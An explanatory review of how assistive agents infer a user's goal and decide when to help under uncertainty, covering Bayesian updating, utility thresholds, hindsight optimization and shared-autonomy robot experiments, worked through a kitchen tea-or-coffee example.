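# When an assistant should act before it knows what the user wants

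## What does it mean to act before the goal is known?

Goal inference is working out what a person wants from what they say and do. An assistant needs it whenever the user has not fully spelled out the goal, whether the assistant is a robot arm, a household robot or a program that carries out tasks on a computer. The inference takes time, and meanwhile the user is working or waiting. At each moment the assistant must either help based on what it has inferred so far or hold off and find out more. Researchers in decision theory, computer science, cognitive science and robotics have studied versions of this choice.

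An assistant that waits until the goal is clear can end up hardly helping at all. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, had people steer a robot arm by joystick towards a bite of food on a plate. One version of the controller gave no help until it was confident which bite the person wanted. On average it first reached that confidence after 29.4 seconds, and it helped for only 31% of the time.

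Consider an assistant in a kitchen with someone who wants tea, coffee or juice. The goal is what the user wants in the present task, and the assistant cannot see it. With no reason to favour any drink, the assistant gives each a probability of 1/3. The user then takes a mug. Someone making tea would do that with probability 0.9, someone making coffee with probability 0.8, and someone pouring juice, who would more often reach for a glass, with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers:

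P(goal | mug) = P(mug | goal) × P(goal) / P(mug)

Multiplying 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 by 1/3 gives 0.300, 0.267 and 0.100. These add up to 0.667, which is P(mug). Dividing each product by this sum gives the assistant's belief: 0.45 for tea, 0.40 for coffee and 0.15 for juice. Given the mug, juice is less than half as likely as before, and tea is only slightly more likely than coffee.

The figures 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 have to come from some model of how people behave. The usual choice is the noisily rational user, or Boltzmann model. A person with a given goal takes an action with probability proportional to exp(−β × C), where C is the effort required by the easiest route to the goal that starts with that action. Easier routes are more likely, but harder ones remain possible. β sets how reliably the person picks the easiest route. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) explain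 that with β near zero the person acts at random, and as β grows without limit the person takes only the best actions, choosing evenly among any that tie. If the only alternative to the mug is a glass, and β is 1, then 0.9 for tea means that starting with the glass would take the tea drinker about 2.2 more units of effort than starting with the mug. For coffee the difference is about 1.4, and for juice the glass takes about 0.85 units less effort than the mug.

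The model is popular but crude. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses it while noting that it accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones. *LESS is More* (2020) describes another fault. If a person has one route to the left and three nearly identical routes to the right, all equally good, the model puts the chance of going left at 0.25, where 0.5 would be the natural guess. The same fault can affect the kitchen example. If three identical mugs sit beside one glass and the assistant counts each mug as a separate option, its belief after the user takes a mug is 0.39, 0.38 and 0.23. Taking a mug is now weaker evidence only because the assistant counted the mugs separately.

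Whatever model an assistant uses to infer the user's goal, it should count only the user's own actions as evidence. Javdani and colleagues warn that when a robot and a person move the same arm, a robot that treats the arm's whole movement as evidence will grow more confident in whichever goal it was already steering towards. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe a less obvious version of this error in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. An assistant that has stood still so far, and counts its own stillness as part of the user's plan, will infer that the user's goal requires no help.

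### Convergence, including on the wrong goal

If the user then takes a teabag, the belief will shift to tea and probably stay there. Convergence is the point from which the belief stays concentrated on one goal. Earlier work on goal recognition also uses the term. In *Statistical Goal Parameter Recognition*, Blaylock and Allen (2004) collected 457 sessions in which Linux users carried out a set task, and had a program guess the type of task after each command. They counted a session as converged if the program reached the right answer and kept to it until the end. When the program was allowed only one guess after each command, 37.9% of sessions converged, after an average of 3.5 commands out of 5.9.

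An assistant can guess the user's goal correctly well before it converges, meaning that it makes no more wrong guesses. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated 967 cooking sessions in which a robot inferred the dish from the cook's actions and a few stated preferences. The robot first named the right dish about 20% of the way through a session, but made its last wrong guess at about 60%. When it could ask questions, its last wrong guess came at 6 to 7%. These figures were calculated from finished sessions. In the middle of a task, an assistant knows only that it gives one goal a probability of, say, 0.9, and has to use that high probability as a proxy for convergence.

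The stand-in can fail badly because the belief can settle on a goal the user does not have, for example when the user model is wrong. Suppose every glass is in the dishwasher. A user who wants juice will take a mug, but so would a user who wanted any other drink, so the mug is not evidence and the belief should stay at 1/3 each. An assistant that thinks there were glasses on the shelf will still move to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies mistakes like this about what the person could have done, and finds that in the most extreme case they push the belief strongly towards the opposite of the truth.

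Wrong user models vary in how much damage they do. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming noisy rationality led to very poor inference when the simulated person was short-sighted. In many cases, though, modelling the right type of irrationality gave much better results, even when its exact strength was wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show theoretically that tiny, specially constructed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large inference errors. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the inference error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Both works concern inferring a person's whole scheme of preferences, which is harder than picking one drink from three. It also matters whether the assistant can recover from a wrong inference. In the simulated puzzles of *Online Bayesian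 Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), where the player plans imperfectly, a simpler method that counted every detour heavily against a goal became over-confident and was slow to recover.

The assistant can also become confident in the wrong goal if the true one is missing from its list. Suppose the user wants cocoa, but the list contains only coffee, tea and juice. Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another, so an action with probability 0.02 under coffee and 0.01 under tea or juice shifts the belief as much as one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. If each further action is twice as probable under coffee as under tea or juice, five such actions raise the probability of coffee from 0.40 to 0.96.

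As *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) recounts, Berk showed in 1966 that when none of the hypotheses is true, a Bayesian belief concentrates on the one closest to the truth. The closest hypothesis is the one with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one set of probabilities predicts data that another set generates. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to much richer families of hypotheses, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends it to learners whose actions affect the data they see. This last case is nearer to an assistant's, since early help changes what the user does next.

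A belief can also look settled when no hypothesis is closest to the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a learner who considers only two possibilities for a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. Yet each head multiplies the odds on the second possibility by four, and each tail divides them by four, so a surplus of six heads produces odds of 4,096 to 1. In 100 fair tosses, there is a surplus of at least six heads or six tails about 62% of the time. More tosses will eventually swing the odds back, but anyone who acts in the meantime is nearly certain of a hypothesis that is no more accurate than the other.

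There are partial defences against the user's goal being missing from the robot's list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate β along with the goal. If the person looks close to random under every goal on the list, the robot treats the input as unexplained and gives it less weight. The researchers acknowledge that with a rich enough list, some wrong goal will explain the input fairly well, and the robot will treat the effect of the missing goal as noise. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to propose new goals during the task. They cap each goal's probability at 0.95, and the robot hands full control back when the user's movements fit none of the goals. Eleven of their 12 participants preferred the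 system to three alternatives, although it differed from those in more than its list of goals.

### Two reasons an inference is unfinished

In the kitchen example, the assistant's belief stands at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and thinking more about the mug will not improve it because the assistant has already used all the information the mug provides. To distinguish tea from coffee, it needs to see something that has not happened yet, such as the user opening the tea caddy. Many of Blaylock and Allen's sessions were like this. Some users began with a command that only prints the current folder, which reveals almost nothing about their goal. In some tasks, it was unclear until the last command whether the user meant to move files or copy them.

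Lazarski and Fisac calculate the limit. In their block-building example, one target shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the other allows it at the side or on top. If the user puts it at the side, the robot's probability for the first shape can rise from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), even if the robot models the user as perfectly rational. A starting probability of 0.2 can rise only to one third. They call this maximum an inference ceiling, and it applies to a robot that interprets each action only as a step in the task. An assistant facing this kind of uncertainty can only watch for longer or ask.

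An inference can also be unfinished because the assistant has not yet made full use of what it has seen. To arrive at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, it must work out how the user would make each drink in this particular kitchen. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that computing the belief requires simulating plans for each goal, and that planning is itself often intractable. Suppose the assistant has worked through tea and coffee but has only a rough guess of 0.6 for juice. Its belief is then 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. After a little more computing, it replaces the 0.6 with 0.3, and its belief in juice drops to 0.15 even though the user has not moved. At every step, the program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues searches further for good plans under each goal, revises its cost estimates, and reweights the goals accordingly.

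Language models can fail to use the evidence they have about an agent's goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on standard planning puzzles with an average of about 14 candidate goals, and compared them with a conventional program that counts the necessary steps an agent has completed towards each goal. When shown every action, the conventional program included the right goal in its top choice 98.8% of the time. OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS scored 96.9%, GPT-5.4 78.5% and the older GPT-4o 44.8%. GPT-4o had scored 44.3% when shown only a tenth of the actions, so seeing the rest barely improved its score.

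The experiment shows that the evidence was sufficient and that some models failed to use it, but not how much of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-OSS extra computation alone would have closed. GPT-OSS wrote far more before finishing, about 7,800 tokens (fragments of text) per full-view puzzle against about 900 for GPT-4o. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and the required format put the scores before any written explanation.

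### What the assistant can do about it

With its belief at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the assistant can act, compute, watch or ask. It could act by filling the kettle, which suits both tea and coffee, or by fetching the teabags, which suits only tea. A mistaken action may take effort to undo, and the best action depends on how much each is worth under each goal. Computing takes time and processing power, so it is worthwhile only if the result is likely to improve the action by enough to outweigh the delay. Deliberation means any computation before acting, whether to infer the goal or to plan the help. Watching also takes time, and leaves the user to do the work alone. Asking takes the user's attention, and is worthwhile only when the answer could change what the assistant does.

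Each of these options draws on a budget, meaning a limit on time, computation or the user's attention, or a penalty for using them. In three trials with a physical robot, Ghose and colleagues' system needed 12 to 14 seconds of computing per step, long enough for a person to fetch the teabags without help. Their robot also applied a penalty for interruptions that was high just after a question and fell steadily with time. The options can overlap. An assistant that computes while the user keeps moving is also watching, and the user's next action may answer the question it was working on.

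Three formal descriptions make the problem precise. The simplest is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a cost or reward for each step, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. If the user had said "tea", the assistant would face an MDP in which the state is where the mug, kettle and teabags are, and the task is to reach a finished cup at the lowest total cost.

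When a decision-maker cannot see the whole state, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The decision-maker receives observations that bear on the hidden part of the state and chooses actions according to its belief about that part. Javdani and colleagues describe assistance as a POMDP in which only the user's goal is hidden. The assistant can see the mug and the kettle, but it has to infer that the user wants tea from its observations, which are the user's actions.

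In a POMDP, the assistant is the only decision-maker, and the user is a source of evidence whose behaviour follows a fixed rule. In an assistance game, the user makes decisions too. As Lazarski and Fisac define it, a human and a robot take turns acting and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. Because the human gains when the robot guesses correctly, the human has a reason to act informatively, and may reach for the tea caddy before the mug to show that the goal is tea. The robot then has a reason to read the order of those actions as a message. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that once the designer fixes a model of how the human behaves, the assistant's side of the game becomes a POMDP again. If that model is of a noisily rational user who ignores the assistant, the assistant will treat taking the caddy out first as only another step towards making tea,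 even when the user meant it as a signal.

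## What should the assistant do with the belief it has now?

In the kitchen example, the assistant gives tea a probability of 0.45, coffee 0.40 and juice 0.15. It can choose a sensible action without settling on one drink by estimating how much each action would help or hinder the user for each drink they might want, then weighting those estimates by the drinks' probabilities.

### The threshold for a single goal

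The simplest case has one possible goal and one way to help with it. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, analysed it in 1999. Let G mean that the user has the goal and A that the program acts, with ¬ for "not". There are four possible outcomes, and each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user:

- u(A,G): the program helps, and the user wanted the help.
- u(A,¬G): the program helps, and the user did not want it.
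- u(¬A,G): the program does nothing, and the user wanted help.
- u(¬A,¬G): the program does nothing, and the user wanted nothing.

If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of acting is p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G). The expected utility of doing nothing is p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G). Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives:

p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

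The bracket on the left is what the user gains from wanted help, and the bracket on the right is what the user loses from unwanted help. Solving for p gives the threshold above which the program should act:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The threshold p* is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Suppose that steeping tea saves the user 80 seconds if the goal is tea and wastes 60 seconds if it is anything else. Then p* is 60/140, or about 0.43. The assistant assigns tea a probability of 0.45, so if it could only steep tea or wait, it should steep tea, even though the user probably wants something else.

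Designers often pick a threshold by intuition. Horvitz points out that any such threshold implies a judgement about utilities, whether or not the designer made it consciously. For instance, a threshold of 0.8 is right only if unwanted help harms the user four times as much as wanted help benefits them.

The threshold, p*, also depends on the circumstances. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because unwanted help then does more damage. If a wrong pot of tea wasted 140 seconds instead of 60, the threshold for steeping would rise from 0.43 to 0.64. When the user is in a hurry, p* falls because going without wanted help is worse.

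Horvitz built this analysis into LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook e-mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Users could set either the utilities or the probability thresholds directly.

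LookOut also couldn't always determine what to put in the calendar. If a message implied a meeting but not a definite day and time, the program showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz's principle is to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. A view of the right week is useful whichever day the meeting falls on, but the user has to notice and undo an appointment on the wrong day.

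The paper describes LookOut's design but does not report a trial of whether the thresholds saved anyone time. Its user data are about when to offer help. The longer a message was, the longer people preferred to spend on it before accepting help, though the preferred delay levelled off for the longest messages. LookOut therefore based the delay before its offer on the message's length.

### Several goals and several actions

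The user in the kitchen has three possible goals. Suppose that on each turn the assistant either boils the kettle, steeps tea (heating the water as part of the job), grinds coffee or waits. The table shows how many seconds each action saves the user under each goal, with a minus sign where it wastes time. The last column weights these figures by the assistant's belief in each goal.

| Action | Tea (0.45) | Coffee (0.40) | Juice (0.15) | Expected value |
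|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil the kettle | +60 | +60 | −10 | 49.5 |
| Steep tea | +80 | −60 | −60 | 3 |
| Grind coffee | −60 | +80 | −60 | −4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Boiling the kettle has the highest expected benefit by a wide margin, although it is not the best action for any single drink. Tea drinkers would gain more from steeping, coffee drinkers from grinding, and juice drinkers from being left alone. An assistant that first predicts the goal, and acts only if its confidence reaches 80%, does nothing here because the most probable goal has a probability of 45%. It therefore misses 49.5 seconds of expected benefit.

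The earlier threshold of 0.43 was correct for a choice between steeping and waiting, but it no longer matters once the assistant can also boil the kettle. Suppose the user has ruled out juice, so the probability of tea is p and the probability of coffee is 1 − p. Boiling is worth 60 for any p, steeping is worth 140p − 60, and grinding is worth 80 − 140p. Grinding is therefore best when p is below about 0.14, steeping is best when p is above about 0.86, and boiling is best in between. When p is 0.5, steeping and grinding are each worth only 10.

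In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend Horvitz's comparison to language-model agents. Their general rule is that if each action's expected utility forms a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user has some need, the best action can change only where two lines cross above all the others. They warn that a fixed threshold on that probability alone may not be optimal.

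The kitchen example shows a similar problem with using a threshold on the probability of the leading goal. If the belief is 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for coffee, boiling is worth 60 and steeping is worth 52. If it is 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for juice, boiling is worth 46 and steeping is still worth 52. The assistant is equally confident of tea in both cases, but the best action depends on what the user might want instead.

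Tang and colleagues correct a simple table of averages in two more ways. In the table, waiting has a value of 0, but its value should include the chance that the assistant can still help on the next turn, perhaps with better evidence. An average can also hide a small risk of serious harm, so they exclude any action that the user has not authorised or whose probability of severe loss exceeds a set limit, however large its expected benefit.

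### Cost-to-go when the goal is unknown

Over a longer task, the value of an action depends on everything that follows it. Cost-to-go is the total cost that remains between a given state and the goal. Javdani and colleagues, whose robot arm helped people reach for food, start with the case where the robot knows the goal, g. Let x be the present state, u the user's action and a the robot's. V_g(x) is the lowest expected cost-to-go from x. The expected cost of a particular action, if the robot does as well as possible afterwards, is:

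Q_g(x, u, a) = C_g(x, u, a) + E[V_g(x′)]

Here C_g is the immediate cost, x′ is the next state, and E stands for the expected value.

When the robot does not know the goal, it needs a single policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it has seen so far, that does well on average over all the goals. The lowest expected cost-to-go under belief b is then:

V*(b) = min over policies of E_g[cost-to-go of the policy under g]

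Finding the best policy requires planning for every belief the robot might later hold, which is generally intractable. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that existing solvers cannot handle the natural-language goals and messages of conversational assistants.

Hindsight optimization avoids the difficulty by swapping the minimum and the expectation:

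V^HS(b) = E_g[min over policies of the cost-to-go under g] = E_g[V_g(x)]

Each goal now gets its own best policy, as if the robot would find out the goal before having to commit itself. To choose its next action, the robot

1. works out Q_g(x, u, a) for each goal and each action, treating the goal as known;
2. averages the results for each action, weighting the goals by its belief;
3. takes the action with the lowest average.

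The present action still has to serve all the goals at once. Only the later ones get the benefit of hindsight.

This method underestimates the true cost. Suppose the kitchen assistant can take only one helpful action. It must choose the same action for all three drinks, and the most it can save on average is 49.5 seconds, by boiling the kettle. The method assumes the assistant will choose with hindsight, steeping for a tea drinker, grinding for a coffee drinker and waiting for a juice drinker. That would save an average of 0.45 × 80 + 0.40 × 80 + 0.15 × 0 = 68 seconds, so the estimated cost is 18.5 seconds too low. The estimate can never be too high, because a policy made for one goal does at least as well on that goal as a policy that has to serve them all.

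The same optimism makes information look worthless. Suppose the assistant has one extra turn before its helpful action. It could step round the counter to see which tin the user is looking at, which would reveal the drink but get in the user's way and delay them by 5 seconds. It could also wait, which here would reveal nothing. Looking first is really worth 68 − 5 = 63 seconds, and waiting is worth 49.5. Hindsight optimization also gives looking a value of 63, but it gives waiting a value of 68, because it assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after this turn anyway. So the assistant waits, learns nothing and then boils the kettle.

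Javdani and colleagues accept this flaw because a person steering a robot arm constantly supplies new evidence. To gather information deliberately, the robot would have to move the arm to wherever the user's next input would best show which goal they want. Javdani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. Hindsight optimization is also fast. The controller can update its help 50 times a second because each Q_g is calculated as if the user will stop steering and the robot will finish alone.

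Lazarski and Fisac prove that assuming uncertainty will vanish after one step is exactly right in assistance games where the user can signal any goal without giving anything up. In their block-building example, a user whose shape allows the next block at the side or on top loses nothing by always choosing the top, so a side placement can signal the other shape. Once both players follow this convention, a single block reveals the goal. The proof takes the limit of perfectly rational players, and they say the approximation is rarely exact in POMDPs generally.

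### When no move helps every goal

Hindsight optimization gives early help only if some available action is good for several goals. If a robot hand is midway between two objects, 20 centimetres from each, moving it 1 centimetre to the left brings it 1 centimetre closer to one and takes it 1 centimetre further from the other. If the two goals are equally likely and cost is proportional to distance, the move gains nothing on average. Moving forwards or backwards would take the hand further from both.

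If the hand instead starts 20 centimetres behind that midpoint, each object is about 28.3 centimetres away, and moving 1 centimetre forwards brings the hand about 0.7 centimetres closer to both. The assistant can now help, even though its belief has not changed. Javdani and colleagues illustrate the same contrast. Their controller moves forward from behind the midpoint even when the two goals are equally likely, but at the midpoint it gives no help at equal probabilities and more as one goal becomes likelier. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, moving 1 centimetre from the midpoint towards the likelier object brings the hand 0.4 centimetres closer to the intended object on average.

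In predict-then-act, the amount of help depends on the assistant's confidence in one goal. An assistant that minimizes expected cost instead uses its whole belief and the positions of the hand and the objects. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) also uses the whole belief, but trains a neural network to decide how much the robot's input should replace the user's.

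### Planning for the steps that goals share

An assistant can also look directly for what the person's possible goals have in common. In *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners*, Freedman and Zilberstein (2017) observe that a program may recognise a person's goal too late to compute a useful response. In their method, recognition and planning exchange intermediate results while the person is still acting.

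*Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (Freedman, Fung and colleagues, 2019) describes a working program that breaks each possible goal into the conditions that must hold when it is complete. For each condition, the program adds up the probabilities of the goals that include it. Any condition whose total reaches a threshold becomes part of an intermediate goal, and an ordinary planner finds the steps to achieve that goal.

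In the kitchen, "the water is hot" is part of both the tea goal and the coffee goal, so it scores 0.85. "There is tea in the mug" scores 0.45, and "there is coffee in the mug" scores 0.40. With a threshold of 0.8, the intermediate goal is hot water, and the assistant boils the kettle. With a threshold of 0.9, no condition qualifies and the assistant does nothing. With a threshold of 0.4, all three qualify, and the planner searches for a way to put both tea and coffee in the only mug.

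Both failures occurred when Freedman and colleagues demonstrated the program at a conference. The user and the program took turns stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. The user announced the word at the start, but the program had to infer it from the user's moves. If "mother" and "father" were both likely, a low threshold could require both the "o" and the "a" to sit directly on top of the "t". No plan can achieve that, so the program passed its turn. If the two words together had a probability of 0.8 and the threshold was 0.9, the program found nothing to do and also passed.

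The program also needed to wait a suitable time before helping. When it started at once, it had so little evidence that it sometimes picked steps that made no sense to the user. When it started late, the user had already done much of the work and found the help less useful. A few games also failed because the program ran out of plans and passed its turn while holding a block that the user needed. These are observations of about fifteen people who watched or played during one hour, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

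An assistant can find shared steps without estimating how much each step helps, so the method is easier to set up than an expected-cost calculation. But without those estimates, the assistant can choose badly. Boiling the kettle passes the 0.8 threshold whether it delays a juice drinker by 10 seconds or 1,000. With the other payoffs unchanged, waiting is better once that delay exceeds 340 seconds.

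### How hard is the best choice, and how good is a greedy one?

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) gives early results on how much computation the best choice requires, and *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller account. They study hidden-goal MDPs, which are POMDPs in which only the user's goal is hidden, as in the kitchen, and the goal stays fixed throughout the task.

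Choosing the assistant's actions optimally in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly. The result holds even if every action has a predictable effect on the world, because the user's behaviour can still be random.

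The proof turns a PSPACE-complete problem in logic into an assistance task. The assistant and the user take turns setting variables in a formula to true or false. The user's hidden goal is to make one clause of the formula true, but the user sets variables at random, so the assistant can't learn from these actions which clause it is. The assistant must choose settings that work for every clause and every random choice. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with real assistance, where people's actions usually reveal something about their goals.

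They therefore study a narrower model, the helper-action MDP. Before each of the user's actions, the assistant offers to help with one action. If that action suits the user's goal, the user accepts and the assistant scores a point. Otherwise, the user ignores the offer without penalty. Regret is how many fewer points the assistant scores than one that knows the goal, which here equals the number of ignored offers.

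A simple greedy rule does well in this model. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done so far, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. If the user refuses and does something else, the assistant removes every goal that its offer suited and every goal that the user's own action does not suit. The remaining goals have at most half the earlier total probability, since otherwise the assistant would have offered the action the user took.

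Because each refusal at least halves the remaining probability, and the true goal never leaves the list, an assistant is refused at most log₂(1/P) times when the user's goal has initial probability P. Averaged over the goals, this limit is the entropy of the initial probabilities, which measures how uncertain the assistant is at the start. With N goals, the entropy is at most log₂ N. For three equally likely drinks, log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so the user refuses at most one offer. For 1,000 equally likely goals, the user refuses at most nine. No rule can do much better in every case, because Fern and colleagues construct tasks in which any assistant is refused at least ½ log₂ N times on average.

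The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that a wrong offer carries no penalty, whereas steeping the wrong drink in the kitchen wastes 60 seconds. It also assumes that the user accepts every suitable offer and never takes an action that doesn't suit the goal. A noisily rational user sometimes takes such an action, and doing so even once could permanently remove the true goal from the list.

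For the general problem, Fern and colleagues use the same expected-cost calculation as hindsight optimization. They point out that when the goals are very uncertain, the calculation often favours doing nothing, because that does no harm. One of their shortcuts for estimating the cost assumes that the assistant helps once and the user then finishes alone. Javdani and colleagues instead assume that the user stops and the robot finishes.

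They tested two versions of this approach with 12 graduate students in a game where the player crosses a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold. The player normally has to open every door, but the assistant can open one in advance. The two versions cut the players' actions by 55% and 51% on average. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%. Even an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by only 78%, because the player always opened the first door. There was no penalty for opening a wrong door, so the game favoured early help.

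In simulations of the same game, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but choosing each action took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. The reported spread in the savings, 15 to 17 percentage points, was larger than the gain.

### Adding the user's words

People often say what they want as well as acting on it, though not always clearly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply expected cost to such instructions in a system called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). CLIPS assumes the user has planned what both partners should do and then mentions a few important steps of the plan. For each possible goal, it works out such a plan and the short commands the user might give to summarise it. A language model then estimates how likely the user would be to express each command in the words they actually used.

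These estimates update the belief the same way an action does. Suppose the user in the kitchen asks for a teaspoon, and the probability of that request is 0.3 if they want tea, 0.3 if they want coffee and 0.05 if they want juice. The belief becomes 0.51 for tea, 0.46 for coffee and 0.03 for juice. The request doesn't help distinguish tea from coffee, but it raises the expected value of boiling the kettle from 49.5 to 58 seconds.

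CLIPS then averages the expected cost of each available action over the possible goals and plans, and chooses the action with the lowest average. In one puzzle, the user is trying to reach one of several coloured gems and asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. Only one of them leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks that one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and 25 problems in a simulated household. On the gem puzzles, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a version that used only the user's words and 0.31 for one that used only the user's actions. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, scored 0.29. The other systems that went on to complete the puzzles made plans 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as those of CLIPS, and these plans required 1.18 to 1.58 times as much effort from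 the user. In the household, their plans were 1.30 to 1.48 times as long.

The researchers also asked 100 people how the assistant should help in the gem puzzles. CLIPS's choices matched their average ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.96. However, CLIPS was assisting a simulated user, and the instructions were written text.

The results are better evidence for combining words with actions than for minimising expected cost. The experiment did not compare CLIPS with a version that used a confidence threshold instead of its action rule, so it does not show how much that rule contributed. CLIPS also stopped updating its belief after the instruction, so it learned nothing from the user's later moves. Its action rule, hindsight optimization, assumes that the remaining uncertainty is about to disappear, but with a fixed belief the uncertainty never did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning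 over possible future beliefs instead, so that an assistant could tell when it is worth gathering information before helping.

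## Does early help work when people share control with a robot?

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine control a robot or a task together. Unlike the tests of CLIPS, experiments in shared autonomy have used real people to compare early help with waiting until one goal is clear. Most of these experiments compare early help with policy blending, in which the robot mixes its own movements with the user's.

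### Mixing two sets of commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe blending as a weighted average. At each moment the user commands a movement, U. The robot predicts the user's goal and works out the movement it would make towards that goal, P. The arm then makes this movement:

(1 − α) × U + α × P

The weight α is called the arbitration function. When α is 0 the user has full control, and when it is 1 the robot does.

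Suppose the user in the kitchen is steering a robot arm towards a shelf with a tea tin and a coffee tin. The user pushes the joystick straight ahead at 10 centimetres a second. The robot predicts that the user wants the tea and would move left at the same speed. If α is 0.2, the arm moves 8 centimetres forward and 2 to the left each second. If α is 0.8, it moves 2 forward and 8 to the left.

Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction. Confidence can be the probability of the predicted goal, or it can be based on distance, assuming that a goal is more likely to be the right one when the arm is closer to it. The distance formula is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 for a tin 30 centimetres away and 0.75 for one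 10 centimetres away. Timid arbitration keeps α small even when confidence is high, while aggressive arbitration makes α large even when confidence is low.

The two commands can cancel out. For example, the arm stops if the user pushes left, the robot pushes right equally hard, and α is 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always free the arm by pushing another way, with two exceptions. The first is when the robot directly opposes every possible push with exactly the weight that cancels it, which only an adversarial robot would do. The second is when the robot's command is to stay where it is and α is 1 whatever the user does. This second case matches what happened in a later experiment with bolts, described below.

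Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight people to control a robot by moving their own bodies, to find out what people want from arbitration. The task was always to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. The experiment varied how aggressive the help was, whether the robot predicted the right object and how hard the task was. Participants preferred aggressive help on hard tasks but were split on easier ones.

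This pattern could explain a disagreement in earlier research. You and Hauser found that people preferred a fully autonomous mode for a complex movement problem, whereas Kim and colleagues found that people preferred manual control for grasping objects. Autonomy was much more efficient than manual control in the first case, but took about as long in the second. In their longer account, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that arbitration should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user, and even on who the user is. Eight people are too few to establish how it should depend on these factors, but task difficulty also mattered in the next experiments.

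### Early help against blending

Blending normally helps with only the most probable goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, call the usual version predict-then-blend. When tea is only slightly more probable than coffee, as in the kitchen example, an arm that blends cautiously does very little, and one that blends aggressively heads for the tea tin. An arm that uses hindsight optimization averages each movement's score over all the goals, so it can move at once towards the shelf that holds both tins.

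Ten people used a robot arm to grasp objects with both methods. They finished faster and needed to give less input with early help, but they felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, though the difference was not statistically significant. Several explained that they were trading control against efficiency. Javdani and colleagues were surprised, because earlier work had found that people were more satisfied when they finished sooner, even if they gave up some control.

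The controller's design may be part of the reason. Its cost function can include a penalty for departing from the user's command, and a designer can set that penalty as high as they like. In the experiment, however, the robot planned as if it would finish the task alone, so its plan included no penalty for disagreeing with the user.

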